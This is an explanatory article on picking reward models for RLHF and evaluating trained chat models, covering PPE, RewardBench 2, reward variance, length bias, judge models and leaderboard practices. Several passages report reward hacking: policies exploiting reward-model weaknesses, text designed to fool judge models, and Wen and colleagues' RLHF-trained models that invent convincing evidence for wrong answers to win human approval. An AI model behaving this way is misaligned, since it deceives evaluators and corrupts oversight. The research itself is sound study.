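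PPE was the first reward-model benchmark whose development included training policies with the reward models and collecting human votes on those policies. Frick and colleagues took nine popular reward models with high RewardBench scores and used each to train a separate copy of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Every copy used the same 8,000 prompts and the same 16 sampled answers per prompt. For each prompt, the reward model's top-scoring answer was the preferred one, and another answer, drawn at random by rank, was the rejected one. The team trained each copy on these pairs with DPO, then deployed the copies on Chatbot Arena for six days in September 2024, alongside three unmodified Llama models.

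The site uses the Bradley-Terry model to turn votes into ratings. A language model gets a higher rating when people choose its answers more often. The 95% intervals extend 8 to 10 points either side of each rating.

| Reward model | Rating of the trained policy | Change from the untouched model |
|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 1216 | +38 |
| Athene-RM-8B | 1209 | +31 |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 1204 | +26 |
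| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 1200 | +22 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 1189 | +11 |
| None (the untouched Llama 3.1 8B Instruct) | 1178 | 0 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 1176 | −2 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 1173 | −5 |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 1173 | −5 |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 1172 | −6 |

Four of the nine reward models produced policies that rated no higher than the untouched model. The intervals for these policies overlap with the untouched model's, so the four reward models may have done no harm, but there is no sign that they helped. Size was also a poor guide, since the reward model with 340 billion parameters came last and one with 8 billion came second.

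RewardBench scores correlated negatively with these ratings. The team had deliberately picked reward models near the top of the list, so this does not show that a high RewardBench score is a bad sign in general. Among models that all score well, small differences may mostly reflect how closely their developers had tuned them to that benchmark. Malik and colleagues saw a hint of this too, as RewardBench and RewardBench 2 scores agreed less closely for other developers' reward models than for their own.

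PPE's own measures did better. Plain accuracy on the human-preference half predicted the final ratings best, with a reported correlation of 0.77. Measures of whether a reward model ranked the 20 Arena models correctly had almost no predictive value. A reward model can get that ranking right by averaging over thousands of answers, even if it misjudges many individual pairs, but DPO trains on individual pairs.

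A reward model's accuracy in its weaker categories also predicted the ratings better than its average accuracy did. The team scored each reward model separately on hard prompts, easy prompts, maths, coding and other categories. The correlation with the ratings peaked at 0.80 when they used each model's accuracy in one of its weakest categories. Their explanation is that a policy can exploit a reward model's weakness in any one domain, even if the reward model is strong in others.

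This explanation is plausible, but nine reward models are too few to establish it. A measured correlation of 0.77 from nine points is compatible with a true value from about 0.2 to 0.95, so the difference between 0.77 and 0.80 means little. The team also compared many combinations of measure and domain, and with so few points, some will look predictive by chance.

DPO is also an easier test of a reward model than PPO. In the DPO experiment, the reward models scored only answers from the original Llama. Under PPO, a reward model must score answers from a policy that keeps changing in response to those scores. Frick and colleagues acknowledge that PPO may require different things from a reward model.

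### Choosing answers and training a policy

Malik and colleagues tested both uses. They first had Tülu 3 8B SFT, an open model fine-tuned only by imitation, write 16 answers to each prompt in seven standard tests of maths, coding, knowledge, reasoning and instruction following. They then used each of 113 reward models to select the highest-scoring answer to each prompt. The correlation between a reward model's RewardBench 2 score and the average result of its selected answers was 0.87. Scores in the Factuality domain were the best single predictor, and scores in the Maths domain predicted maths and coding results especially well.

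In earlier tests with stronger models writing the answers, most answers were correct, so it made little difference which one a reward model chose. The 0.87 therefore describes a situation where the choice matters a lot. A developer with a strong model would probably see a weaker relationship.

The PPO test used each of 17 reward models to train the same Tülu model. Before this training, the model averaged 54.1 over nine tests, and a version the Tülu team had trained with DPO scored 60.3. The table gives ranges for four groups of reward models. The best-of-16 and PPO columns use different sets of tests, so scores can be compared only within a column.

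| Reward models | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine from the policy's lineage, with similar training prompts | 49.8–68.5 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Three like these, but trained on reversed preferences | 6.1–41.4 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Three from a different lineage | 69.5–72.6 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |
| Two from the policy's lineage, with different training prompts | 65.8–67.1 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |

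In the first group, the reward models' benchmark scores differ by almost 19 points, while the scores of the policies trained with them differ by 1.2. The correlation between the two, calculated from the published figures, is about −0.26. The best policy overall came from a reward model that scored 55.5, well below the group's top score. The benchmark does identify the bad reward models in the second group, and training with the worst of them lowered the policy's score to 38.0.

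The third group is the most surprising. Its reward models have the highest benchmark scores in the experiment and are the best at choosing among 16 answers, yet PPO with them improved the policy by only 0.4 to 2.3 points, compared with 5.4 to 6.6 in the first group. These reward models were trained from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, whereas the policy was a Tülu model. Both starting models come from the same pretrained Llama and differ only in their later training. Malik and colleagues reran these cases with a weaker KL penalty, and the gap remained.

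They conclude that a reward model should come from the same lineage as the policy. They advise applying a high-scoring reward model's data and settings to one's own model instead of downloading the finished network. This is sensible for anyone with a similar set-up, but the evidence for the general rule is thin because it comes from three reward models and one policy. They didn't try training a Llama policy with the same reward models, so these three could be poor training signals for any policy.

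The PPE results also suggest that lineage matters less with DPO. The policy was Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, and it was rated higher after training with InternLM2-7B-Reward, which is from an unrelated family, than with Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B.

Switching to another benchmark would not have helped. Malik and colleagues also scored the 17 reward models on RewardBench, RM-Bench and both halves of PPE, and those scores correlated with RewardBench 2 scores at 0.89 to 0.97. The three very bad reward models inflate these correlations, because every benchmark ranks at least two of them at the bottom. But the mismatched Llama reward models also scored high on the other benchmarks, and one of them had the highest RewardBench score, 89.3.

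### Why training can be slow with a perfectly accurate reward model

Best-of-N uses only the order of the scores, so it picks the same answer whether the lead is 3 points or 0.003. A reinforcement learning update also depends on the size of the gaps, since it makes an answer more likely in proportion to how far its score exceeds the average. If every answer the policy is likely to write gets almost the same score, the policy hardly changes.

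Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, measure this with reward variance. For a prompt $x$ and a policy $\pi$, it is

$$\mathrm{Var}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}[r(x,y)] = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\Big[\big(r(x,y)-\bar r(x)\big)^2\Big]$$

where $\bar r(x)$ is the average score of the policy's answers to that prompt. Suppose the policy writes four answers equally often, and one reward model scores them −0.5, 0, 0 and 0.5. The reward variance is 0.125. A second reward model scores them −0.05, 0, 0 and 0.05. It ranks them identically, so it has the same accuracy, but its reward variance is 100 times smaller.

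Multiplying the second model's scores by ten would remove the difference, so researchers can compare variances only after putting all reward models on a common scale. Variance then reflects how much of its range a reward model uses on the answers this policy actually writes. For example, a reward model might score fluent text far above gibberish but give nearly equal scores to all fluent text. Its reward variance would be low for a policy that always writes fluently.

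Razin and colleagues prove a lower limit on training time. Let $t_\gamma$ be the time until the policy's average reward on some prompt has risen by a chosen amount $\gamma$. Then

$$t_\gamma = \Omega\!\left(\Big(\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\mathrm{Var}_{y\sim\pi_0(\cdot\mid x)}[r(x,y)]\big]\Big)^{-1/3}\right)$$

where $\pi_0$ is the policy at the start, the outer average runs over the training prompts, and $\Omega$ means "at least a constant times". The constant depends on $\gamma$, the KL penalty, the answer length and the network. If variance falls by a factor of 1,000 and the rest stays the same, the minimum time rises by a factor of 10. The limit applies to true quality as well as to the proxy reward, because a policy that barely moves can't improve by any measure.

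Earlier work had shown that the gradient, which sets the direction and strength of each update, shrinks as variance falls. That result left open whether training could start slowly but soon speed up. The new part of the proof rules this out by showing that the terms governing how fast the gradient can grow are also small. "Time" here means progress through an idealised run with exact gradients and tiny updates. In practice, low variance means that a run needs more updates, but each update takes the same time on the hardware.

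A second theorem shows that, for any starting policy, some perfectly accurate reward model makes improvement arbitrarily slow. This model ranks every pair of answers correctly but gives all the likely answers nearly the same score. Another reward model ranks almost every pair wrongly but still produces fast improvement, because it scores one good answer far above the rest. The proof assumes a simplified policy with a separate adjustable number for every possible answer, and it shows only that such reward models exist. Razin and colleagues stress that accurate reward models are not bad in general.

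A third theorem, with the same simplification, shows that the starting policy can affect which of two reward models is better, because reward variance depends on the answers that policy generates. This could help explain the lineage result if the Llama reward models scored the Tülu policy's answers too similarly, but nobody has shown that this was the cause.

### Testing variance against accuracy

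To test the theory, Razin and colleagues trained a 2.8-billion-parameter policy with RLOO, a reinforcement learning method that needs less memory than PPO. ArmoRM, one of the nine reward models in the PPE experiment, served as the gold reward. They trained five proxy reward models that differed in how much of their data came from the policy's own answers, from all of it to none. They added an artificial sixth by moving the gold scores closer together without changing their order, so it had perfect accuracy and low variance.

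The proxy trained entirely on the policy's own answers had a variance of 0.63. It was 66% accurate on the policy's answers and 63% accurate on answers from a public dataset. The proxy trained on none of the policy's answers had a variance of 0.31, and was 59% accurate on the policy's answers and 76% accurate on the public ones. A developer relying on a public benchmark would have preferred the second proxy, although it was less accurate on the answers it would have to score in training.

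The next table shows how each property correlated with the gain in gold reward after one pass through the training prompts. Pearson correlation measures how well a straight line fits, and Spearman correlation compares only the rankings.

| Property of the reward model | Pearson | Spearman |
|---|---|---|
| Reward variance | 0.83 | 0.71 |
| Accuracy on the policy's own answers | −0.28 | 0.20 |
| Accuracy on the public dataset's answers | −0.51 | −0.54 |
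| Accuracy on both kinds of answer | −0.40 | 0.20 |
| Variance averaged with accuracy on both kinds | 0.94 | 0.83 |

Variance correlated even more closely with the gain in proxy reward (Pearson correlation 0.98). Variance and accuracy together best predicted the gain in gold reward. This fits the theory that variance affects how fast the proxy reward rises, while accuracy affects how much of that rise carries over to the gold reward.

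The negative correlations for accuracy call for caution because they rest on at most seven reward models, including the artificial model that the researchers built to be accurate and slow. The researchers note that the relationship can differ for other sets of reward models. Among the five ordinary proxies, variance and accuracy on the policy's own answers rose together, so those five can't show which of the two mattered.

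For the first couple of passes, training on some proxies raised the gold reward faster than training on the gold reward itself, whose variance was only 0.26. With longer training, the gains from the proxies levelled off sooner than those from the gold reward, and gold reward can eventually fall. The more accurate reward models also tended to reach a given gold reward with less KL divergence. The best reward model for a short run may therefore not be the best for a long one.

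In a further experiment, the team used four public reward models to train several policies, and the reward model that increased the gold reward most depended on the policy. The one with the lowest RewardBench score, 65.4, had the highest reward variance for every policy, and training with it produced the largest increase in the reward it assigned. But it was inaccurate, and the gold reward didn't rise to match. High variance therefore doesn't show that a reward model is good, although very low variance is a reason to expect slow training.

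All of these gains were measured with ArmoRM's scores, without human judges. In the PPE experiment, the policy trained with ArmoRM rated only 11 points above the original model, so a gain in ArmoRM's scores may not be a large gain to people.

### Checking the reasons as well as the verdict

Some newer reward models, called generative reward models, write out an assessment of two answers before naming the better one, so researchers can check the reasons as well as the choice. Lai and colleagues compared two of them, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, whose accuracies differed by less than one percentage point on each of three benchmarks, including RewardBench 2 and the human half of PPE. They used each to train a copy of Qwen3-8B. Reward rose steadily in both runs, but the copy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving on outside tests, while the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed.

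The difference was in the reasons the models gave. In one example, a user writes that a presentation went terribly. A reward model correctly picks the sympathetic answer over the clinical one, but gives as its reason that the sympathetic answer uses bullet points. A policy trained on such judgements could learn to write bullet points and leave out the sympathy. Lai and colleagues call a correct verdict with a wrong reason spurious correctness, and measure it as the share of correct verdicts whose reasons don't match a reference explanation. On RewardBench 2, the rate was 37% for RRM-32B and 20% for Qwen3-14B. On the human half of PPE, it was 62% for RRM-32B and 37% for Qwen3-14B.

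The team then counted a judgement as correct only if both the verdict and the reasons were right. Across the three benchmarks, this stricter score had a correlation of 0.92 to 0.96 with the quality of the trained policies, compared with 0.22 to 0.38 for ordinary accuracy.

These striking figures come from a small experiment with one starting policy and a handful of reward models, two of which the team had trained specifically to give better reasons. The reward model that caused the collapse also raises the correlation. Among the others, better reasons did not always go with a better policy. One 14-billion-parameter reward model, trained only on verdicts, gave worse reasons than the original Qwen3-14B on all three benchmarks but produced a slightly better policy, with an average of 59.4 against 59.1.

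Gemini 3 Pro, another Google model, wrote the reference explanations for most items and also judged whether each reward model's reasons matched them. A valid reason missing from Gemini's explanation could therefore count as spurious. The researchers checked Gemini's judgments against those of human annotators. They also argue that strong models tend to arrive at the same good reasons, since those from other companies have low spurious rates too. The method can't be applied to an ordinary reward model that outputs only a number.

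### When the right answer depends on the user

In all the benchmarks so far, one answer is supposed to be better for everybody, or at least for most people. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) instead contains 2,830 pairs in which the better answer meets a particular user's stated needs and the worse one does not. The best reward model tested scored 75.9% in its strongest domain.

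Most of the reward models were given only the question and the two answers, with no information about the user, yet they still beat 50%. The human ratings may explain why. The rejected answers were meant to be as good as the chosen ones apart from personal fit, but raters gave them 4.3 to 4.6 out of 5 for helpfulness, compared with 4.9 to 5.0 for the chosen ones. A reward model can therefore get some of these pairs right by picking the more helpful answer.

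Ma and colleagues describe their benchmark as strongly correlated with the quality of trained policies, but the Spearman correlations are 0.26 for best-of-16 and 0.37 for PPO. They tested six reward models and a policy of half a billion parameters. Two unrelated rankings of six items would have a correlation of at least 0.37 about a quarter of the time. The older personalised benchmarks did worse, at 0.14 or below, but this experiment can't show that the new one predicts anything about training. The reported confidence intervals for each reward model's accuracy are narrow because each domain has about 1,000 pairs, but they don't make up for having only six reward models.

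### How the company could choose

Benchmarks are most useful for screening. Suppose the company with the chat assistant finds 20 reward models to download, each with about 8 billion parameters. According to Malik and colleagues, running RewardBench 2 on a model of that size takes around 8 minutes, so testing all 20 would cost about $8 at the company's rates. The company could safely drop any that score near or below chance, and any that do badly in the domains its customers need. If it planned to use best-of-N without changing the assistant's weights, it could reasonably take the top scorer.

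For reinforcement learning, the company would do better to test the remaining candidates on the assistant's own answers. It could measure reward variance without human labels by sampling ten answers to each of 100 customer questions and putting the candidates' scores on a common scale. It could then drop any candidate that gives answers to the same question nearly equal scores. Measuring accuracy on the assistant's answers requires labels, but 300 new comparisons would cost $150, and the company could use them to test every candidate.

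The company could then train with the two or three best reward models. Frick and colleagues built PPE because full training runs followed by human evaluation are too expensive for large models, but at this company's scale, one run costs $72 and a 300-pair comparison of the result costs $150. Trying three reward models would therefore cost $666.

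## How is the quality of the trained model measured?

The company has to find out whether the trained assistant is better than the old one, whichever reward model it chooses. It could ask people to compare answers without telling them which model wrote which, or enter the assistant on a public arena where visitors vote. Instead of people, it could use a judge model, a language model prompted to grade or compare answers. It could also run a program that checks whether answers obey explicit instructions.

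Human raters, arena voters and judge models all report preferences, and the reward model learned from preferences too. The trained model can therefore score higher on these tests by writing longer or more persuasive answers that are no more correct.

### What each test observes

In a blind comparison, a person reads a prompt and two answers in random order and picks one. The company's 62% win rate came from such a test. It is the most direct evidence of what one group of people prefers on one set of prompts, but weaker evidence of accuracy, because someone who spends two minutes on a pair will notice tone and layout but may not look up a delivery date.

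Visitors to Chatbot Arena, the site that hosted the PPE votes, write their own prompts, so developers can't prepare for a fixed list of questions. However, the prompts may be very different from a company's customer enquiries. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) treat the site's ratings as the standard that automatic tests should match, but warn that internet users may focus more on surface features than on facts. In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024) report that collecting enough votes on a new model typically takes weeks or months.

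Judge-model benchmarks are faster and cheaper than human evaluation. AlpacaEval 2 has 805 fixed instructions. For each one, GPT-4 Turbo compares the model's answer with a baseline answer, also written by GPT-4 Turbo, and gives the probability that the model's is better. The win rate is the average of these probabilities. Arena-Hard-Auto makes similar comparisons on 500 prompts, with an older version of GPT-4 as the baseline. WildBench uses difficult requests from real chatbot users.

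Judge models often favour whichever answer comes first, so AlpacaEval randomises the order. This keeps the bias from helping either model overall, but individual verdicts can still be wrong. If a judge picked the first answer regardless of content in a fifth of cases, a true win rate of 62% would be measured as about 60%.

A fixed baseline also makes a benchmark less sensitive as models improve. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, an improvement that raises a 50% win rate to 55.4% would raise a 90% win rate to only 91.8%. By October 2024, the best verified scores had already reached 82.6% on Arena-Hard-Auto and 8.96 on MT-Bench, an older benchmark where the judge gives marks out of 10. Arena-Hard's developers released a second version in 2025 with new prompts and stronger baselines.

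IFEval, which Google researchers released in 2023, needs no judge because a short program can check its instructions, such as a minimum number of words or a ban on commas. The program checks only the constraint, so a useless answer with the right number of words passes. IFBench, released in 2025, uses unfamiliar kinds of constraint because developers had tuned their models to the kinds in IFEval.

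These tests are still a good check on preference scores, because a response can't pass them just by sounding confident. If the win rate rises while compliance falls, the policy may be pleasing judges at the expense of following instructions. But once a developer rewards the policy for passing such tests, they are no longer an independent measure.

### How votes become a rating

Chatbot Arena's ratings use the Bradley-Terry formula, but in different units from a reward model's scores:

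$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-(R_A - R_B)/400}}$$

Here $R_A$ and $R_B$ are the two models' ratings, and one unit of reward corresponds to $400/\ln 10$, or about 174 rating points. The ratings are the values that make the votes the site collected most probable.

In the PPE experiment, the best policy rated 38 points above the model it started from. The formula gives $1/(1+10^{-0.095})$, or 0.554, so voters who saw answers from both would prefer the policy's answer about 55% of the time. The company's 62% win rate corresponds to a gap of 85 points.

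The formula also predicts the results of comparisons that nobody has made. If A beats B 60% of the time and B beats C 60% of the time, the odds multiply to $1.5 \times 1.5 = 2.25$, so A should beat C 69% of the time. This assumes that one number per model is enough to describe voters' preferences, which isn't always true. Voters might prefer detailed answers to chatty ones, chatty answers to brief ones, and brief answers to detailed ones.

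*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) lists two further assumptions, that the votes are an unbiased sample of each model's performance and that chains of comparisons connect all the models. If two groups of models are never compared, directly or through other models, the votes contain no information about the groups' relative quality.

### How much of a gain comes from longer answers?

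In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured how much of the reward gain from PPO came from longer answers. They trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models on three datasets: WebGPT (general questions with human preference labels), Stack (technical questions labeled by upvotes), and RLCD (conversations with machine-generated preferences).

One study sorted answers into length bands 20 tokens wide and compared the average scores before and after training within each band. For example, suppose short answers score 1.0 before training and 1.1 after, and long answers score 2.0 before and 2.1 after. If the share of long answers grows from 20% to 80%, the average score rises from 1.2 to 1.9. Only 0.1 of that 0.7 gain comes from better answers at a given length.

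| Dataset | Average tokens, before and after | Total reward gain | Gain within length bands | Share not due to length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 100, 230 | 0.82 | 0.02 | 2% |
| Stack | 203, 257 | 0.89 | 0.48 | 53% |
| RLCD | 59, 94 | 0.94 | 0.25 | 27% |

The WebGPT and Stack figures rest on little overlap, because few length bands contained many answers from both before and after training. Singhal and colleagues therefore repeated the runs with three times the KL penalty to increase the overlap. The shares not due to length were then 15% for WebGPT, 57% for Stack and 19% for RLCD. The Stack model's answers were already close to the length limit before training, which left less to gain from making them longer.

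Next, the team replaced the reward model with a formula that uses only the length of an answer and a target length $L$:

$$r(y) = 1 - \left|\frac{\mathrm{len}(y)}{L} - 1\right|$$

When judge models compared the trained policies with the starting models, policies trained without a learned reward won 56% of the time on WebGPT, 59% on Stack and 64% on RLCD. Policies trained with a learned reward won 58%, 58% and 63% of the time. These win rates are too close to tell which policies used a reward model.

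Some of the improvement may have been real, however, because the judges were not simply rewarding length. On WebGPT, the policy trained on length alone averaged 118 tokens, about half the length of the ordinary PPO policy's answers. Picking the longest of eight answers from the starting model raised the average to 141 tokens, but the win rate was only 48%. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty discouraged repetition and padding, so the policy could reach the target length only by adding useful detail. This fits the results on WebGPT and RLCD, where removing the penalty produced longer answers and win rates of 53% and 51%.

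The team traced the length bias mainly to the reward models. When they balanced the WebGPT preference pairs so that longer answers were not preferred more often than shorter ones, the correlation between score and length fell from 0.72 to about −0.1. Accuracy also fell, from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely better than guessing. The original reward model seems to have learned mostly to favor longer answers.

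### Adjusting for length and style

The judge in AlpacaEval also favours long answers. Dubois and colleagues correct for this with a regression that predicts each verdict from three terms:

$$P(\text{win}) = \sigma\!\left(\theta + \phi\,\tanh\frac{\Delta\mathrm{len}}{s} + \psi\,\gamma_x\right)$$

The function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns the total into a probability, as in the Bradley-Terry model. The first term, $\theta$, is the model's overall advantage over the baseline. The second term depends on $\Delta\mathrm{len}$, the difference in length between the two answers, divided by its standard deviation $s$. The tanh function flattens out, so each further increase in length has a smaller effect. In the third term, $\gamma_x$ is the difficulty of the instruction, and $\psi$ is how much that difficulty affects the model compared with the baseline.

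After fitting the regression, the team removes the length term and recalculates the win rate. Suppose the length term contributes 0.6 and the other two terms add up to −0.2. The raw win rate is $\sigma(0.4)$, or 60%, and the length-controlled one is $\sigma(-0.2)$, or 45%.

Length control changed the leaderboard considerably. In March 2024, an open Mistral model from the company Snorkel had a raw win rate of 34.9%. It had been trained with DPO, and a reward model picked the best of its 16 answers to each prompt. The June 2023 version of GPT-4, whose answers were less than half as long, had a raw win rate of 15.8%. With length control, the Snorkel model scored 30.0% and GPT-4 scored 30.2%.

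AlpacaEval's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena across 38 models rose from 0.94 to 0.98, although the improvement fell just short of statistical significance. The models on AlpacaEval's leaderboard differed widely, with win rates from about 2% to 50%, so a high correlation doesn't show that the test can reliably compare two checkpoints from one training run.

Chatbot Arena's style control applies the same idea to human votes. It adds answer length and counts of headings, lists and bold text to the regression that produces the ratings.

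Such adjustments can remove real quality, because the regression adjusts for length whether it comes from padding or useful detail. A customer who asks how to return a faulty kettle needs the address and the deadline, and an answer that includes both will be longer than one that leaves out the deadline. If the longer answer wins for that reason, the regression attributes part of the win to length, and removing the length term lowers the model's score. The same is true of a numbered list that makes instructions easier to follow. Dubois and colleagues describe the comparison at equal length as a simplifying assumption. If a developer publishes raw and adjusted win rates along with average lengths, readers can see how much the results depend on that assumption.

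Adjusting win rates for length also removes only part of length's effect. When Dubois and colleagues asked GPT-4 Turbo to be either concise or detailed, its raw win rate ranged from 22.9% to 64.3% and its length-adjusted win rate from 41.9% to 51.6%. In *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024), the length-adjusted win rate of a Llama 3 model ranged from 23% to 29% depending on the length requested in the instructions.

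A developer could exploit the correction for answer length. Dubois and colleagues cut a GPT-4 model's answers to a few characters unless they were much better than the baseline's and about as long, so that the regression would attribute the shortened answers' losses to length. The raw win rate was 3.7%, but the length-adjusted rate was 25.9%. A safeguard in the fitting procedure reduced the adjusted rate to 12.2%, still more than three times the raw rate.

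### When the judge and the reward model make the same errors

A judge model and a reward model can share a length bias. As with the proxy and gold models in Gao's experiments, they may also share other errors if they learned from similar preference data or come from the same model family.

Gao's simple noise model can be extended to show how much shared errors inflate a judge's verdicts. Suppose the judge's score, like the proxy score, is quality plus bell-curve noise. If an answer scores above average on the proxy, the share of that advantage that the judge will also report is, on average,

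$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\text{quality}) + \mathrm{Cov}(\text{proxy noise},\,\text{judge noise})}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{quality}) + \mathrm{Var}(\text{proxy noise})}$$

If true quality, the proxy's errors and the judge's errors all vary equally, an answer that scores 2 points above the mean on the proxy is on average 1 point above it in quality. A judge whose errors are unrelated to the proxy's gives the answer the correct 1 point on average. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the judge gives it 1.5 points, and if they are identical, it gives the full 2. Adding more test prompts makes the judge's average more precise but doesn't correct the overestimate.

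Judges seem to favour their own answers, although the evidence from Dubois and colleagues is preliminary. They had three judges compare several models with GPT-4 Turbo. Mistral Large won 33% of comparisons when GPT-4 Turbo was the judge, 28% when Claude 3 Opus was, and 46% when it judged its own answers. But Mistral Large gave other models high scores too, including 47.5% for Claude 3 Opus, which gave itself 43.3%. All three judges ranked the five models in the same order. The choice of judge could matter more when comparing two checkpoints of one policy, which may differ by only a few points.

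To test the effect of drawing training data and test prompts from the same source, Singh and colleagues fine-tuned models on mixtures with different shares of Chatbot Arena data. Increasing that share from 0% to 70% raised the win rate on Arena-Hard, whose prompts also come from Chatbot Arena, from 23.5% to 49.9%, but there was little benefit on other tasks.

This experiment used supervised fine-tuning without a reward model, so it doesn't isolate shared errors. The models may have learned what arena visitors ask, which answers the judge model scores highly, or both. But the experiment shows that a large gain on a judge-model benchmark can be mostly specific to that benchmark.

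A developer can reduce the risk that the judge shares the reward model's errors by choosing a judge from a different model family. Comparing some of the judge's verdicts with human ones helps detect any errors that remain. If the judge picks the new policy much more often than people do on the same pairs, part of the measured gain probably comes from shared errors.

Judges also make errors that no person would make. Zheng and colleagues tested a "null model", a program that returned the same irrelevant text for every prompt. With GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, the null model outscored the best verified model on three benchmarks.

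| Benchmark | Null model | Best verified model |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | 86.5% | 57.5% |
| Arena-Hard-Auto | 83.0% | 82.6% |
| MT-Bench, out of 10 | 9.55 | 8.96 |

Simply asking the judge for a high mark won less than 1% of comparisons, so the high scores required text designed to confuse the judge. Keeping the benchmarks' prompts secret is not enough protection, because Zheng and colleagues developed that text without using them. On AlpacaEval 2, length control raised the null model's win rate above its raw 76.9% because its text was short.

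These scores are for a judge from late 2023, and newer judges may not score the same text as highly. Ordinary training is also unlikely to produce such text by accident. Still, a policy trained directly on a judge's verdicts could learn subtler ways to exploit the judge. Anyone who read a few of the null model's answers would spot the problem immediately, which is a good reason to read some answers before trusting any benchmark score.

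### Testing 27 versions and publishing one

Human votes avoid these failures, but a developer can still get a misleading rating by choosing which results to publish. Singh and colleagues examined data from 2 million Chatbot Arena comparisons, covering 243 models. They found that some companies tested several private versions of a model and published only the best. Meta tested 27 private versions before releasing Llama 4.

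If the measured ratings of the versions follow a bell curve with standard deviation $s$, the best of 10 versions will be about $1.5s$ above the average, and the best of 27 about $2s$. Singh and colleagues give inconsistent figures for this gain in their simulation, mentioning about 100 points for 10 versions in one place and about 50 points for 20 in another. The first would require an $s$ of about 65, and the second about 27.

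In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena, which runs the site, objects that the simulated spread was arbitrary and argues that helping developers find their best version is good. That is true to the extent that the versions really differ, but the practice still helps companies that can test many of them. The rating is inaccurate if the winning version was partly lucky in its votes.

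LMArena estimates the effect at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. A rough calculation gives a similar figure. With 3,000 votes against evenly matched opponents, the standard error of a rating is about 6 points, so the luckiest of 50 equally good versions would be overrated by about 14. An 11-point lead corresponds to a head-to-head win rate of only 51.6%, but it is as large as the whole gain from training with ArmoRM in the PPE experiment.

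Singh and colleagues also submitted two identical copies of one model, which received ratings of 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. LMArena replies, correctly, that the error margins overlap and the difference is noise. This doesn't answer the criticism, because a company that published only the higher rating would be presenting noise as quality.

The two sides also disagree about who gets the most of the site's data, which developers can use for training. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of it, and fully open-source models 8.9%. LMArena disputes the last figure and says that open models account for 40.9%. Most of this disagreement is about definitions, since the estimate from Singh and colleagues rises to 38.6% if it includes models with public weights but undisclosed training data.

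Both sides have an interest in the outcome, and several of the critics work at Cohere, which enters its own models on the site. LMArena says any developer may test as many versions as capacity allows. It also promised that if a developer tested more than ten versions in parallel, it would label the rating provisional until 2,000 new votes arrived.

New votes also correct the bias from picking the best of several private tests. If people compared five equally good checkpoints with the company's old assistant, using 300 pairs each, the highest measured win rate would be about 3 percentage points too high on average. Collecting votes on another 300 pairs for the winner would cost $150 and give an unbiased estimate.

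### When people approve of wrong answers

Even a well-run human comparison can favor wrong answers if the judges can't recognize them. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, using two tasks with known answers. In one, a 7-billion-parameter model answered a two-choice question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, a model of the same size wrote a program.

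The team trained the models with PPO. For the reading task they used two learned rewards, one from a general reward model based on Chatbot Arena votes and one from a reward model fitted to people's judgements of this kind of argument. They had too few human judgements of programs to train a reward model for the programming task, so they used a fixed rule that required a program to pass only the two easiest tests for each problem. They chose this rule because a pilot study had shown that people mostly rely on a few simple tests.

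They then hired 35people to judge the reading answers and 10 students with programming experience to judge the programs. The reading judges had the passage and three minutes per question, while the programmers had ten minutes and could run their own tests. None of them knew whether an answer came from before or after training. In all three set-ups, approval rose after training, but correctness barely changed.

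| Reward used in training | Change in approval (points) | Wrong judgements, before and after | Wrong answers people accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| General reward model | +9.4 | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Task-specific reward model | +6.0 | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Two easy program tests | +14.3 | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

After training with the task-specific reward model, the reading judges were wrong 58.5% of the time, which is worse than random guessing. The trained model argued more consistently for its wrong answers and made up more convincing evidence. The trained model's programs were harder to read but often passed the few tests people wrote. The readers used their full three minutes in both conditions, and the programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so less effort from the judges doesn't explain the results. When Wen and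 colleagues rewarded actual correctness, the models became more accurate and misled people far less often.

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found serious problems with the training set-up for the reading task. The code cut the passages so short that, by GPT-4o's assessment, 86% to 88% no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward models didn't see the passage. With no way to work out the answer, the policy could raise its reward only by sounding more convincing. When they reran the original set-up, the policy chose the same answer letter about 98% of the time.

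Chandna and colleagues then gave the full passages to both the policy and the general reward model, switched to Llama 3.1 8B, and had the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas it had stayed at about 50% in the original setup. When they used the new model and prompts with the shortened passages, accuracy stayed near chance, so most of the gain came from access to the full text.

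They tested only the general reward model on the reading task and didn't repeat the human study. In the programming task, the code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions, but they didn't rerun that training. According to Chandna and colleagues, the original team considers the limited information deliberate, because real judges also lack the time to check everything.

The critique greatly weakens the claim that ordinary RLHF makes models misleading, but it has less bearing on whether human evaluation is reliable. The judges in the original experiment had the full passage and still approved up to 70% of the wrong answers. A policy that can't find the right answer, for whatever reason, can therefore still win people's approval.

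### Which test suits which claim

| Claim | Suitable test | Useful check |
|---|---|---|
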